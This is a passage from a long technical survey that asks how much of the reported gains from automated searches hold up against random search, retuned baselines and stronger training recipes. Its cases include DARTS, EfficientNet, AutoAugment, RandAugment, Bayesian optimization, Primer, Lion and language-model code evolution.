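The earlier estimate of 0.35 points used the agreement between the two rankings instead of the size of the accuracy changes. Given this difference in method, the two estimates are reasonably consistent. Both assume that accuracies follow a bell curve and that each network's luck is independent of its design and of the other networks' luck. The first assumption holds only roughly, because the worst network is 3.7 standard deviations below the mean, which would happen in only about 2% of samples of this size from a true bell curve.

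The seed could also matter more than this. For *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks*, Zela, Siems and colleagues (2020) trained 500 architectures from the DARTS space with five seeds each. A single run differed from the mean of the other four by 0.138 points on average, which implies a seed standard deviation of about 0.155. If that value applied to the 214 networks, the seed would explain nearly half of the variance and the winner would keep only about 0.3 points of its lead. The figure may not transfer, because they used their own training setup.

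The same arithmetic gives a rough limit on what a search could gain. Removing the seed variance leaves a standard deviation of about 0.20 points between designs. Choosing the best of 214 random candidates by their true quality, without noise, would therefore give a design about 0.55 points better than average. The leads of 0.35 and 0.42 points that ENAS and NAO had over random sampling are a sizable fraction of this limit, though the experiments used different training setups. A better search strategy could have gained little more unless it found designs much rarer than one in 214.

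The training recipe improved results much more, by over 3 points from the plainest recipe to the fullest. Yang and colleagues also applied these recipes to ResNet-50, a standard network designed by people in 2015, and saw similar results. The improvement therefore didn't depend on using an architecture from the DARTS space.

The number of cells in the network also mattered more than the design of the cell. DARTS searches with a network of eight cells and then builds the final one with 20. When Yang and colleagues trained 32 random designs at two depths, the rankings agreed only moderately (τ = 0.54), and some designs moved by up to 18 places. Changing only the seed altered the ranking about as much. The best cell in the small search network can therefore be ordinary in the larger final network.

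### Networks wired at random

All of these random networks come from human-designed search spaces whose rules fix most of the structure. In the cells of the standard space, for example, every interior node takes exactly two inputs. In *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition* (2019), Xie, Kirillov and colleagues removed many of these rules and generated the connections with classical random graph models.

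The random networks came from three graph models. The Erdős–Rényi model connects each pair of points with a fixed probability. The Barabási–Albert model adds points one at a time and tends to connect them to points that already have many connections. The Watts–Strogatz model places the points in a ring, connects each to its nearest neighbours, and then redirects some connections to random points.

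To turn a graph into a network, the researchers numbered its points and sent data from lower numbers to higher ones. Each point added up its inputs using learned weights, applied the same kind of convolution as every other point, and passed on the result. They joined several of these graphs in sequence to form each full network. For each setting of each model, they generated five networks and reported the mean accuracy of all five rather than picking the best.

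On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, random networks from the best Watts–Strogatz setting averaged 74.7% accuracy under a small compute limit. Searched networks with similar compute ranged from 72.5% to 75.7%, with DARTS at 73.1%. Only one of them, an evolved network called AmoebaNet-C, was clearly better than the random networks. Two small networks designed by people, MobileNet v2 and ShuffleNet v2, scored 74.7% and 74.9%.

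In a larger size, the random networks averaged 79.0% accuracy, compared with 77.1% for ResNet-50. The comparison isn't like for like, because the random networks had about a quarter more parameters and their training included dropout and the random removal of connections, which Xie and colleagues don't list for ResNet-50. With the largest compute budgets, searched networks were still ahead of random ones, at around 82.7% against 81.6%, but they used about 50% more compute and trained for longer.

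The rules that generate candidate networks can strongly affect their accuracy. Among networks drawn from the same graph model with the same setting, the standard deviation was usually only 0.2 to 0.4 points, while average accuracy ranged from 70.7% to 73.8% across models and settings. Xie and colleagues stress that their networks are "not prior free", because a person chose the graph models, the convolution and the way the graphs fit together. They also chose the best setting by trial and error, which is itself a small search. Similarly, they argue that random search succeeded in earlier studies because the people who designed the search space had already done most of the optimization.

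### The narrow-space reply

A defender of NAS can accept all of these results and still argue that search can work, because no strategy can do much better than average in a space that experts have filled with good designs. On this view, a fair test needs a space where candidates differ more. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (Bender, Liu and colleagues, 2020) provides some evidence for this. Its search's lead over the average random network on ImageNet grew from 2.2 to 4.9 points as the search space was widened.

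The reply is a weaker defense of the claims that NAS papers had already made, because so many of those papers used the narrow space. *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022) describes the DARTS space with CIFAR-10 as arguably the most popular NAS benchmark. A network from that space may be excellent, but most of the credit belongs to the people who designed the space and the recipe.

Yang and colleagues recommend that, before searching any new space, researchers train a handful of random architectures from it and report the mean and standard deviation of their accuracy. If the standard deviation is small, a search will probably find little improvement. They also hope for broader spaces that contain bad designs as well as good ones, since a space that guarantees good results limits the search to what its designers already know.

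## EfficientNet and AutoAugment against retuned simple methods

The random networks in the previous section showed that many search strategies added little within their own search spaces. Later researchers carefully retuned simple methods and compared them with two Google projects from 2018 and 2019, EfficientNet and AutoAugment. EfficientNet is a family of image networks that grew out of an architecture search. AutoAugment searches for ways to distort training images, so it changes the training recipe, not the architecture. The recipe had changed CIFAR-10 accuracy by more than 3 points in Yang and colleagues' experiment, and its effect on ImageNet was at least as large.

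### One searched network and seven scaled ones

Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, used architecture search to find only one network. They took their search space from an earlier project on networks for phones, and their search maximized this score:

accuracy × (FLOPs / 400 million)^(−0.07)

FLOPs here are the multiply-and-add operations a network needs to process one image. Because of the exponent, a candidate that needs twice as many operations must be about 5% more accurate in relative terms (80% instead of 76%, for example) to get the same score. The search produced EfficientNet-B0, which has 5.3 million parameters and reached 77.1% accuracy on ImageNet.

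The other seven networks, B1 to B7, came from a scaling rule. For a chosen size φ, the rule multiplies B0's depth by 1.2^φ, its width by 1.1^φ and the side of the input image by 1.15^φ. Tan and Le found these three constants with a small grid search around B0. Computation grows in proportion to depth and to the squares of width and image side, so each step in φ roughly doubles it. B7, the largest, needs about 95 times as much computation as B0 and reached 84.3% accuracy. It matched the best earlier network in Tan and Le's comparison with 66 million parameters instead of 557 million.

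Therefore, none of the 7.2-point gain from B0 to B7 came from further architecture search. The scaling rule did help, because at equal computation, enlarging all three dimensions raised B0's accuracy to 81.1%, while enlarging only one raised it to 79.1% at best.

Tan and Le credit their results to the architecture, the scaling and the training settings together. They trained their networks with AutoAugment, dropout and stochastic depth (randomly skipping layers during training), but took the older networks' scores from earlier papers. They report no random search in EfficientNet-B0's search space, so their results can't show what the search strategy contributed.

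### How much of the lead came from training

In *Designing Network Design Spaces*, Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues (2020) retrained EfficientNets for 100 epochs with no regularization except weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay for these models. EfficientNet-B5 reached 78.5% accuracy, 4.8 points below its published score.

*ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) improved the training recipe for ResNet-50 without changing its architecture. The longest recipe trained for 600 epochs, with stronger image distortions, blended training images, and a different loss and optimizer. It raised accuracy from 76.1%, the score of a widely used public version, to 80.4%. A shorter recipe reached 78.1% and took 15 hours on four graphics processors, compared with 110 hours for the longest. The long recipe did not improve EfficientNet-B0,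 which scored 77.0%, presumably because Tan and Le had already trained it with a strong recipe.

Tan and Le highlight that EfficientNet-B4 scores 6.7 points higher than ResNet-50, which needs about the same number of operations. The retraining experiments measure how much of that lead remains when both networks use the same training recipe.

| Training | ResNet-50 (%) | EfficientNet-B4 (%) | Lead of B4 |
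|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and Le's comparison, different recipes | 76.3 | 83.0 | 6.7 |
| Radosavovic and colleagues, plain recipe | 76.8 | 78.8 | 2.0 |
| Wightman and colleagues, 300 epochs | 79.8 | 82.4 | 2.6 |
| Wightman and colleagues, 600 epochs | 80.4 | 81.6 | 1.2 |

EfficientNet-B4 still leads the retuned baseline by 1.2 to 2.6 points, so most of its original lead came from the training recipe. The remaining lead is too large to be luck. When Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with 100 different seeds, the standard deviation was only 0.10 points. The best seed scored 79.98% against a mean of 79.72%, close to the gap of 2.5 standard deviations expected when picking the best of 100 equal candidates. But the remaining lead reflects all of B4, including its scaling and larger input images, and not just the searched design of B0.

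*Revisiting ResNets* (Bello, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) measured the effects of training recipe and architecture separately in one network. Barret Zoph, who had published the 2016 search for recurrent cells, was a co-author. ResNet-200, a deeper version of ResNet-50, started at 79.0% accuracy. A training recipe close to EfficientNet's raised it to 82.2%, and two small design changes that people had already made by hand raised it to 83.4%. The recipe thus supplied about three quarters of the gain.

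The order of the changes shows why an old baseline is easy to undertune. Training for 350 epochs instead of 90 at first lowered accuracy by 0.5 points because the network overfitted. Adding dropout later lowered it by 0.3 points. Reducing the weight decay then raised it by 1.5 points, since the network already had enough regularization from other sources. A researcher who tested each change on its own might have rejected both longer training and dropout.

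### The same recipe can favor one side

Comparing two networks with the same training recipe can also be unfair. Wightman and colleagues tuned one 300-epoch recipe for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size. ResNet-50 led by 79.9% to 79.6% accuracy with its own recipe, but DeiT-S led by 80.4% to 79.2% with the other, so the winner depended on which recipe both networks shared. When each network is trained with its own recipe, DeiT-S leads by half a point.

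The same problem affects the case for RegNet, a family of networks that Radosavovic and colleagues proposed as a simpler alternative to EfficientNet. They began with a space of about 10¹⁸ designs, trained samples of 500 designs for ten epochs each, and looked for rules that the good designs shared, such as layers that grow wider with depth. These rules cut the space to about 300 million designs. For each size of network, they then took the best of 25 random designs.

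With the plain recipe, EfficientNet was better at small sizes and RegNet at larger ones. At about 4 billion operations, RegNet scored 79.4% and EfficientNet-B4 scored 78.8%. But B5 scored lower than B4 despite needing more than twice the computation, which suggests that the plain recipe gave the large EfficientNets too little regularization. Bello and colleagues point out that nobody had tested RegNet with a state-of-the-art recipe. When Wightman and colleagues trained B4 and a RegNet of similar computation for 300 epochs with their own recipe, B4 scored 82.4% and the RegNet scored 81.3%.

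This objection applies less to RegNet's gain over ResNet-50, because the two families use the same kind of building block. Under the plain recipe, a RegNet with nearly the same running time scored 78.3%, compared with 76.8% for ResNet-50. So architecture still mattered, and after people had narrowed the search space, a random search of 25 candidates was enough to find a better one.

### Fewer operations, more seconds

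Tan and Le's search rewarded networks for needing few operations. They chose this measure because they weren't designing for any particular device, but it predicted speed poorly on the chips that most researchers use. EfficientNet's convolutions need little arithmetic but produce large intermediate results, so graphics processors and TPUs (Google's machine learning chips) spend much of their time moving data instead of calculating.

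Bello and colleagues scaled their improved ResNets to many sizes and timed training steps on TPUs and an Nvidia V100 graphics processor. The table gives seconds per step, with 1,024 images per step on the TPUs.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Parameters (millions) | TPU (s) | V100 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B6 | 84.0 | 43 | 3.0 | 15.7 |
| Retuned ResNet, 350 layers | 84.0 | 164 | 1.1 | 4.7 |
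| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.7 | 66 | 6.0 | 29.9 |
| Retuned ResNet, 420 layers | 84.4 | 192 | 2.1 | 10.2 |

At 84.0% accuracy, the ResNet trained 2.7 times as fast as EfficientNet on TPUs and 3.3 times as fast on the V100, even though it needed 1.8 times as many operations. It also used less than half the memory during training. EfficientNet-B7 remained the most accurate network in the comparison. Bello and colleagues had closely matched EfficientNet's training, and rerunning B0 to B4 with their own choice of image distortions didn't help. The ResNets' speed advantage therefore doesn't come from a neglected EfficientNet baseline.

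Measurements by Wightman and colleagues are consistent with this. On a V100, ResNet-50 classified 2,537 images per second and B4 only 561. ResNet-152 is closer to B4 in accuracy. With slightly more regularization, it reached 82.4%, the same as B4 under the 300-epoch recipe, and ran about twice as fast. B4's published score is still half a point higher, so a user who cares only about accuracy at that size might prefer it.

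EfficientNet compares better on simpler hardware. Tan and Le found that B1 ran 5.7 times faster than ResNet-152 on a single CPU core. B0 also beat the RegNet with similar computation by a point under the plain recipe. For a phone with little memory, the search may well have produced a better network than the alternatives. But the network's main building block came from an earlier hand-designed phone network.

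The retuned ResNet scores also call for some caution, because gains on ImageNet did not always carry over to other tasks. When Wightman and colleagues fine-tuned their best ResNet-50 on five other image datasets, its lead over the old version shrank from 4.3 points on ImageNet to between 0 and 0.7 points, though several of those datasets left little room for improvement. Bello and colleagues saw larger gains with a reduced version of their recipe, which improved a ResNet-152 by at least 2 points on each of five tasks.

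### Searching for image transformations

Researchers had long flipped and cropped training images so that a network would learn to ignore such changes. *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) used a search to choose stronger distortions, and EfficientNet's training recipe included them.

An AutoAugment policy contains five pairs of operations, and each training image gets one pair at random. Every operation has a probability of being applied and a strength. One pair in a policy for photographs of house numbers slants the image with probability 0.9 at strength 7 out of 10, then inverts its colors with probability 0.8. With 16 operations, 11 probabilities and 10 strengths, the number of possible policies is:

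(16 × 11 × 10)¹⁰ ≈ 2.9 × 10³²

The search used a learned controller like Zoph and Le's, but the controller proposed policies instead of architectures. The program scored each policy by training a small network with it. For CIFAR-10, that network trained on only 4,000 of the 50,000 training images, for 120 epochs. After scoring about 15,000 policies, the program combined the best five into one policy with 25 pairs.

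Cubuk and colleagues estimate that AutoAugment's search took 5,000 GPU-hours for CIFAR-10 and 15,000 for ImageNet, or about 208 and 625 GPU-days. *Population Based Augmentation* (2019) explains that the search needed this much compute because it trained thousands of networks to completion to produce the controller's rewards.

AutoAugment lowered the best error on CIFAR-10 from 2.1% to 1.5%. Other researchers had collected a new CIFAR-10 test set. One leading network had an error of 7.7% on it, and the same type of network trained with AutoAugment had 4.4%. Selection bias on the original test images can't explain an improvement that large on new ones.

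### Two settings instead of a search

A year later, *RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019), by several of the same researchers, showed that the controller had been unnecessary. The new method chose operations at random, with equal probability, from a similar list of 14. It had only two settings, the number of operations applied to each image and one strength shared by all of them. This reduced the search space from about 10³² policies to about 100, few enough for a grid search.

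| Dataset and network | Standard distortions (%) | AutoAugment (%) | RandAugment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 96.1 | 97.4 | 97.3 |
| CIFAR-10, PyramidNet | 97.3 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 81.2 | 82.9 | 83.3 |
| House numbers, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 98.5 | 98.9 | 99.0 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.3 | 77.6 | 77.6 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B7 | 84.0 | 84.4 | 85.0 |

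Strong distortions improved every network in the table, and random choices did about as well as learned ones. On CIFAR-10, the researchers tried five settings for RandAugment, compared with 15,000 policies for AutoAugment. The difference in compute is less than 3,000-fold, because each AutoAugment run used a small network and little data. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) calls RandAugment the first search-free method in its field, although RandAugment still uses a small grid search.

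RandAugment probably leads on EfficientNet-B7 because its distortion strength was set for that network. On CIFAR-10, Cubuk and colleagues found that larger networks and larger training sets did best with stronger distortions. AutoAugment had selected its CIFAR-10 policies with a small network and less than a tenth of the data, so their strength was fixed at a level that was wrong for other sizes. DARTS had a similar weakness because it chose cells in a shallow network and then used them in a deep one. The CIFAR-100 result has a similar explanation, since AutoAugment reused its CIFAR-10 policy there while RandAugment was tried with eight settings on CIFAR-100 itself.

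*TrivialAugment* (Müller and Hutter, 2021) removed the remaining two settings. The method applies one randomly chosen transformation to each image and has nothing to tune, so it needs no search. Müller and Hutter present it as matching the state of the art.

### What the simple methods borrowed

RandAugment competes with AutoAugment but builds on it, reusing most of its operations and its scale of strengths. It also drew on *Population Based Augmentation*, whose search found that the best strengths rise during training. Cubuk and colleagues noticed that different operations followed similar schedules, which led them to try a single shared strength. Without these compute-intensive searches, they might not have known that such a simple method was worth testing.

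This is a good reason to give the searches some credit for the discovery. But most of what RandAugment borrowed had come from people. AutoAugment took nearly all of its operations from a standard Python image library and added two from earlier papers. Its controller chose the pairs, probabilities and individual strengths, and RandAugment discarded almost all of those choices without losing accuracy. The useful idea was to distort images more strongly and in more varied ways. Once researchers knew that, they had little reason to run another search of the same kind.

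The objection is weaker for EfficientNet. The retuned ResNets copied much of its training recipe, but architecture search hadn't produced that recipe. Label smoothing (which softens the training labels), stochastic depth, dropout and both design changes that Bello and colleagues used date from 2018 or earlier. RandAugment was the main addition that appeared after EfficientNet, and it accounted for only 0.4 of the 4.4 points that their ResNet-200 gained. A much stronger ResNet baseline was therefore possible when Tan and Le published their comparison.

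## Searches whose gains held up, wholly or in part

Comparisons with tuned baselines and randomly drawn architectures showed that much of the credit given to architecture searches was undeserved. Some searches did better under similar tests, including those over numeric settings, Transformer programs and optimizers. In most of these cases the gain was real but smaller than the headline figure.

### Tuning settings in 128 tries

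The clearest win for a search strategy came from hyperparameter optimization. *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (Turner, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) analyzed a 2020 competition at the NeurIPS machine learning conference. Sixty-five teams submitted programs that tuned standard models such as decision trees and small neural networks. Each problem combined a model, a dataset and a measure of error. A program could try 128 settings per problem, in 16 rounds of eight, and saw only the resulting scores.

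Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to predict the score of any untried setting and how uncertain that prediction is. It then tries settings whose predicted score is high, or uncertain enough that the true score could be high. All of the top 20 teams used a predictive model of this kind.

The organizers rescaled the error on each problem so that the best known setting had an error of 0 and a single random guess had an average error of 1. A program's score was:

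score = 100 × (1 − mean rescaled error)

Random search scored 75.8 with 128 tries, while the winning program, from Huawei, scored 93.5. Random search would have needed about 15,500 tries, or 121 times as many, to match that score. Of the 65 teams, 61 beat random search.

The factor of 121 is large partly because random search improves very slowly after about its first hundred tries. In terms of quality, the winner reduced the distance to the best known settings from 24.2 points to 6.5. The teams also had three months to adjust their programs using feedback on similar problems, while random search has almost nothing to adjust. Existing software packages with default settings matched random search given 1.2 to 21.5 times as many tries, and only 23 teams beat the best package. Someone who installs a good package should therefore expect an advantage closer to twentyfold than a hundredfold.

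Luck had little effect on which team won. The organizers ran each final entry on 60 problems that no team had seen, with 30 repeats per problem, and reran the top 20 with 100 repeats. When they resampled the results, the top five teams finished in the same order 90% of the time. But the entries were scored on validation data, so the competition shows that Bayesian optimization finds settings with better validation scores, and some of that advantage could disappear on fresh test data.

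The organizers had hidden the names of the settings so a program could not recognize a learning rate and start from a typical value. When they reran the entries with the names visible, several teams improved greatly by starting from values that had worked on related problems. So background knowledge can give one method a large advantage even when every method gets the same number of tries.

### A table of every candidate's score

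NAS-Bench-101, the table of CIFAR-10 accuracies that Yu and colleagues used to test weight sharing, allows a similarly controlled comparison for architectures. As *FreeREA* (2022) describes it, each cell has at most seven points and nine connections, and its operations are limited to two sizes of convolution and one kind of pooling. According to *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025), every architecture was trained three times at each of four lengths, from 4 to 108 epochs. That makes just over five million trained networks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Hardware-Aware Neural Architecture Search* (2021) puts the computation at 120 TPU-years.

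With the table, researchers can replace training with a lookup and repeat a search hundreds of times at almost no cost. They can also calculate exactly how well random search should do. If it looks up n of the N architectures, the expected rank of its best one is:

(N + 1) / (n + 1)

Random search with 1,000 lookups among the table's 423,624 architectures should find one ranked around 423rd. An evolutionary search deserves credit if it does better on average with the same number of lookups. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites the paper that introduced the table as one of several successes for evolution, but gives no figure for evolution's advantage. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a small random search could have matched NAO even when NAO used the table's true accuracies.

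### From the Evolved Transformer to Primer

Researchers have proposed many improvements to the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt dozens of them in one codebase and trained them with mostly fixed hyperparameters in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). Most did not help. Usually, the ones that did were minor changes, made the model larger or slower, or had been developed in the codebase used for the test.

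One of the disappointing designs was the Evolved Transformer, which Google researchers produced in 2019 with a search that evolved copies of the original Transformer. In the new comparison its final loss was 1.863, against 1.838 for the ordinary Transformer (lower is better), and it completed 12% fewer training steps per second. Chance does not explain the difference in loss, because across five shorter runs of each design the gap was 0.038 and the standard deviations were at most 0.005. After further training on specific tasks, the Evolved Transformer did better than the ordinary Transformer at language understanding and question answering but much worse at summarization.

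The fixed hyperparameters may have put some designs at a disadvantage. Narang and colleagues checked this for one design, the Universal Transformer, by trying 25 configurations. Its loss improved but never matched that of the ordinary Transformer. They also asked the developers of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed it was correct.

*Primer* (So et al., 2021) explains part of the failure. The Evolved Transformer's search had compared designs after the same number of training steps, which favored designs that learn a lot per step even if each step is slow. On C4, a large collection of web text, the Evolved Transformer was better than the ordinary Transformer after equal steps but no better after equal compute. The Primer search therefore gave every candidate the same amount of compute and scored it by its perplexity at the end.

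The Primer search also used a much wider search space. Its candidates were programs made of basic operations such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication. Even attention, the Transformer's way of combining information from different words, had to be built from these operations. Within five minutes of training, 78% of random programs as long as the Transformer's became numerically unstable, whereas nearly every random design in the DARTS space worked well. To start the search, So and colleagues used copies of the Transformer. They evaluated about 25,000 altered programs, using about 1,150 TPU-days.

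Two changes produced most of the gain. The first concerns ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Primer squares its output:

f(x) = max(x, 0)²

The second change adds a small convolution to the queries, keys and values in attention, mixing each position with the two before it. The researchers recommend a simple version of Primer with only these changes.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the baseline. So and colleagues trained models with about 537 million parameters on C4, using Google's T5 design as the original baseline. They also trained a version of T5 strengthened with three changes that Narang and colleagues had found useful. The table shows how many thousand TPU-hours each model needed to reach a given perplexity.

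| Target perplexity | Original T5 | Strengthened T5 | Primer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.25 | 15.7 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| 12.69 | not reached | 16.5 | 8.3 |

The headline result is Primer's 4.2-fold saving over the original T5, but the strengthened T5 already saves 3.4-fold at the same perplexity, which leaves Primer a further factor of about 1.2. At the lower perplexity, Primer's advantage over the strengthened T5 grows to a factor of 2, because a model of fixed size improves very slowly late in training and a small difference in quality therefore corresponds to many hours of training. So and colleagues warn that such comparisons can be gamed by training the baseline longer than necessary, and followed a published training setup to avoid this.

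At 110 million parameters, the reported speedups imply that the strengthened baseline needs about 1.2 times as much compute as Primer on C4 and 1.5 times as much on a collection of books. An encoder-decoder version of Primer that fills in missing words only tied with that baseline. At 1.9 billion parameters, Primer needed a third of the compute, but the comparison was with a more ordinary Transformer.

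The comparison put Primer at a disadvantage in one respect, because So and colleagues used hyperparameters tuned for the Transformer and did not retune them for Primer. The gains also appeared in three codebases, which is better evidence than a result from the search codebase alone, although the same team ran all three tests.

Researchers at Tencent later tested squared ReLU independently in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026). They compared 19 changes with a modern baseline, using the same data and training recipe. Squared ReLU raised average accuracy on 12 tasks from 48.3% to 48.8% at 1.2 billion parameters, and from 49.9% to 50.8% at 3 billion. They did not test Primer's convolution.

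These differences are encouraging but could be due to chance. At 1.2 billion parameters, Zhao and colleagues ran squared ReLU once and the baseline three times. The gap was 2.36 of the baseline's standard deviations, which was not significant after they corrected for testing 19 changes. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and a t-test that allows for this puts the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance at about 0.18, even before any correction. At 3 billion parameters, they ran each design once. All seven of the promising changes that finished training beat the baseline by at least 0.9 points, but they were compared with the same single baseline run, which may have been unlucky.

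Primer probably does modestly improve language models that predict the next word, but it is harder to say how much evolution contributed. So and colleagues compared searches that started from the Transformer with searches that started from random programs, and the random starts did far worse. This shows the value of a good starting point. Testing the search strategy would also require a comparison with random changes to the Transformer, scored with the same compute but without evolution's rule for choosing parents.

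Even a modest gain can save more compute than the search used. So and colleagues estimate that their search took 2.14 × 10²¹ operations, and that training the ordinary Transformer with 1.9 billion parameters took 2.96 × 10²². Reducing the compute for one training run of that size by a factor of 1.2 would save about 4.9 × 10²¹ operations, more than twice as many as the search took.

### Lion and a properly tuned AdamW

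An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to a network's weights. The standard choice for language models is AdamW, which keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. Chen, Liang and their co-workers searched for a better optimizer, again starting from the standard one. Their candidates were short programs built from 45 mathematical functions, and an evolutionary search inserted, deleted or altered one statement at a time.

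The search produced Lion, after the researchers had simplified the winning program. With gradient g, running average m, weight w, learning rate η and weight decay λ, one step of Lion is:

1. u = sign(0.9m + 0.1g)
2. w ← w − η(u + λw)
3. m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

The sign function makes every weight move by the same amount before weight decay. Lion keeps only one running average per weight, so it uses less memory than AdamW.

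Chen and colleagues compared their evolutionary search with random search over programs and with AdamW after tuning its constants, two baselines that many architecture searches lacked. Both baselines got four times as much compute, yet the evolutionary search clearly beat them on average over five runs. In a separate test of more than two million random programs, the best was still much worse than AdamW.

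This is good evidence that evolution found something beyond better constants. It is weaker evidence that evolution beats random search, because evolution started from AdamW, while random search had more compute but started from nothing. As with Primer, evolution was not compared with random changes to a good starting program.

Candidates also had to work on much larger tasks than the search's scoring tasks. Each scoring task took at most 20 minutes on one chip, while the final tasks could be more than 10,000 times larger. Chen and colleagues repeatedly tested the leading programs on a task about 500 times larger than the scoring task. In half of 50 search runs, performance on the larger task began to fall early, even as the search score kept rising. They therefore chose programs by their performance on a series of larger tasks as well as by search score.

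"Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms" reported that the Lion optimizer reduced pretraining compute by a factor of up to five on a large image collection and up to two on language modeling. It also reported that Lion and AdamW did not differ significantly on some large language and image-text datasets, and that Lion's advantage was smaller with small batches or strong image distortions.

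In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested Lion and nine other alternatives against AdamW. They trained language models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, using one to eight times the standard amount of data for each size. For models up to about half a billion parameters, they tuned every optimizer by changing one hyperparameter at a time until no change helped. Speedup here means how many times as much training text AdamW needs to reach the same loss.

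The usual AdamW baseline was badly tuned. For a model with 100 million parameters, adjusting only the learning rate in a widely used recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, which is about the speedup claimed for many new optimizers. After equal tuning, no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and those that adjust each weight separately, including Lion, averaged less than 1.2 times its speed.

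Using the same settings for both optimizers would also have been unfair, because the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. Small batches don't seem to explain Lion's weak result either. Chen and colleagues saw a smaller advantage for Lion at batch sizes below 64, but Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000 tokens (word pieces), or about 100 sequences.

The fastest optimizers were hand-designed, such as Muon and Soap, which treat a layer's weights as a matrix instead of separate numbers. Their speedup shrank from as much as 1.4x at 100 million parameters to 1.1x at 1.2 billion. That decline is a reason to be cautious about any optimizer tested only on small models, but it doesn't measure how Lion's performance changes with size.

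In tests by Wen and colleagues, most of Lion's claimed twofold speedup on language models disappeared. They did not test its larger gains on images, and they measured speed by the amount of training text, which does not count its saving in memory. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, concludes that rules discovered on small tasks need especially careful testing across model sizes and training conditions.

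### Language models for limited hardware

Recent architecture searches often aim to make a language model smaller or faster, not just more accurate. Examples include Nvidia's *Puzzle* (2024), *Jet-Nemotron* (2025) and *LLMForge* (2026), which targets small devices. Search may have more room to help here because people have spent less effort tuning designs for each combination of memory, speed and chip than for accuracy alone.

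*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes such a search, which Nvidia used to compress a model from 120 billion parameters to 74 billion so that it would run in 24 gigabytes of memory. The developers first converted the memory limit into a target number of parameters, allowing for the low-precision format of the stored weights, the length of the text and the number of simultaneous users. A small trainable component, the router, then learned which parts of the larger model to keep.

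The router was trained with a penalty for missing the target size and a distillation loss, which measures how far the smaller model's outputs differ from the larger model's. The distillation loss also trained the smaller model's weights, so training and architecture search happened together, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the final quality.

The right control would be a model cut down to the same number of parameters, either at random or by a simple hand-written rule, and then distilled in the same way.

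*Nemotron-Flash* (2025) searched for fast small language models and, in a second search, for the best accuracy at a given number of parameters. The design from the second search beat every baseline of about 500 million parameters by more than 1.21% in accuracy and 0.74 in perplexity. If all the models had comparable training, this supports the claim that the design is better than the existing designs it was compared with. Showing what the search strategy added would require a comparison with random designs from the same search space. The project also introduced a new way of normalizing weights, so a gain in its finished models could come from training as well as architecture.

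A search that measures running time or memory on the intended device has an objective closer to what users need than one that counts operations. EfficientNet's search counted operations, which poorly predicted the resulting models' speed on graphics processors. However, an architecture found by measuring on one device may not suit another.

### What the surviving gains have in common

In Primer, Lion and the competition, the search scored each candidate by training it separately instead of using shared weights. This avoided the unreliable rankings that weight sharing can produce, though the scores were still imperfect because Primer stopped weak candidates early and Lion used small tasks. Zoph and Le's recurrent-cell search, which also trained candidates separately, beat random search too.

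Candidates also differed greatly in quality. In Primer and Lion, this was because the search spaces were very wide and most random programs in them were useless. The space does not have to be that wide, since Bayesian optimization still won easily in the competition, where every program was given a short list of settings with sensible ranges. For a search to work, the differences between candidates must be large compared with the noise in their scores.

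Search has sometimes improved results even on objectives that people had not neglected. The searches that produced Primer and Lion improved on the Transformer and AdamW, although researchers had already put great effort into both. However, the gains were small when measured against the strongest human alternatives, and both searches relied on the Transformer and AdamW as starting points.

These successes also did not all hold up fully when others reimplemented them. Wen and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from Lion in language modeling than its developers had claimed, and the gain from squared ReLU in an independent test was too small to distinguish from chance. The competition is the strongest case because its organizers ran every program themselves, on problems the teams had never seen.

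## Language-model search against repeated sampling and classical tuning

The searches that produced Primer and Lion made small random changes to programs, and most of those changes were useless. Newer searches have a large language model write the changes. Because the model has learned from a great deal of code and research, far more of its proposals run and score well. But if it can already write a good program on request, an elaborate search around it may add little. In 2026 several groups tested this with two familiar controls, sampling many programs independently from the model and running a classical hyperparameter tuner.

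### How code evolution works

This kind of search, called code evolution, starts from a working program and an evaluator that runs programs and returns a score. The language model receives the program, its score and often a few earlier programs, and writes a new version. The evaluator scores that version, the search stores it, and a selection rule determines which stored programs go into the next prompt. AlphaEvolve, a closed system from Google DeepMind, and ShinkaEvolve, an open one from Sakana AI, work this way. They also have many extra parts, such as separate subpopulations that keep the programs diverse.

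Language-model search covers a much wider space than the fixed menu of operations in DARTS. A candidate can be any program the model can write, and one edit to a training script can change the architecture, the optimizer and the data handling together. People still decide what the program must output and how the evaluator scores it. The model is also much more likely to write sensible programs than senseless ones, so random samples from it make a much stronger baseline than the random programs that became unstable in Primer's search.

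### Two baselines at $20 a problem

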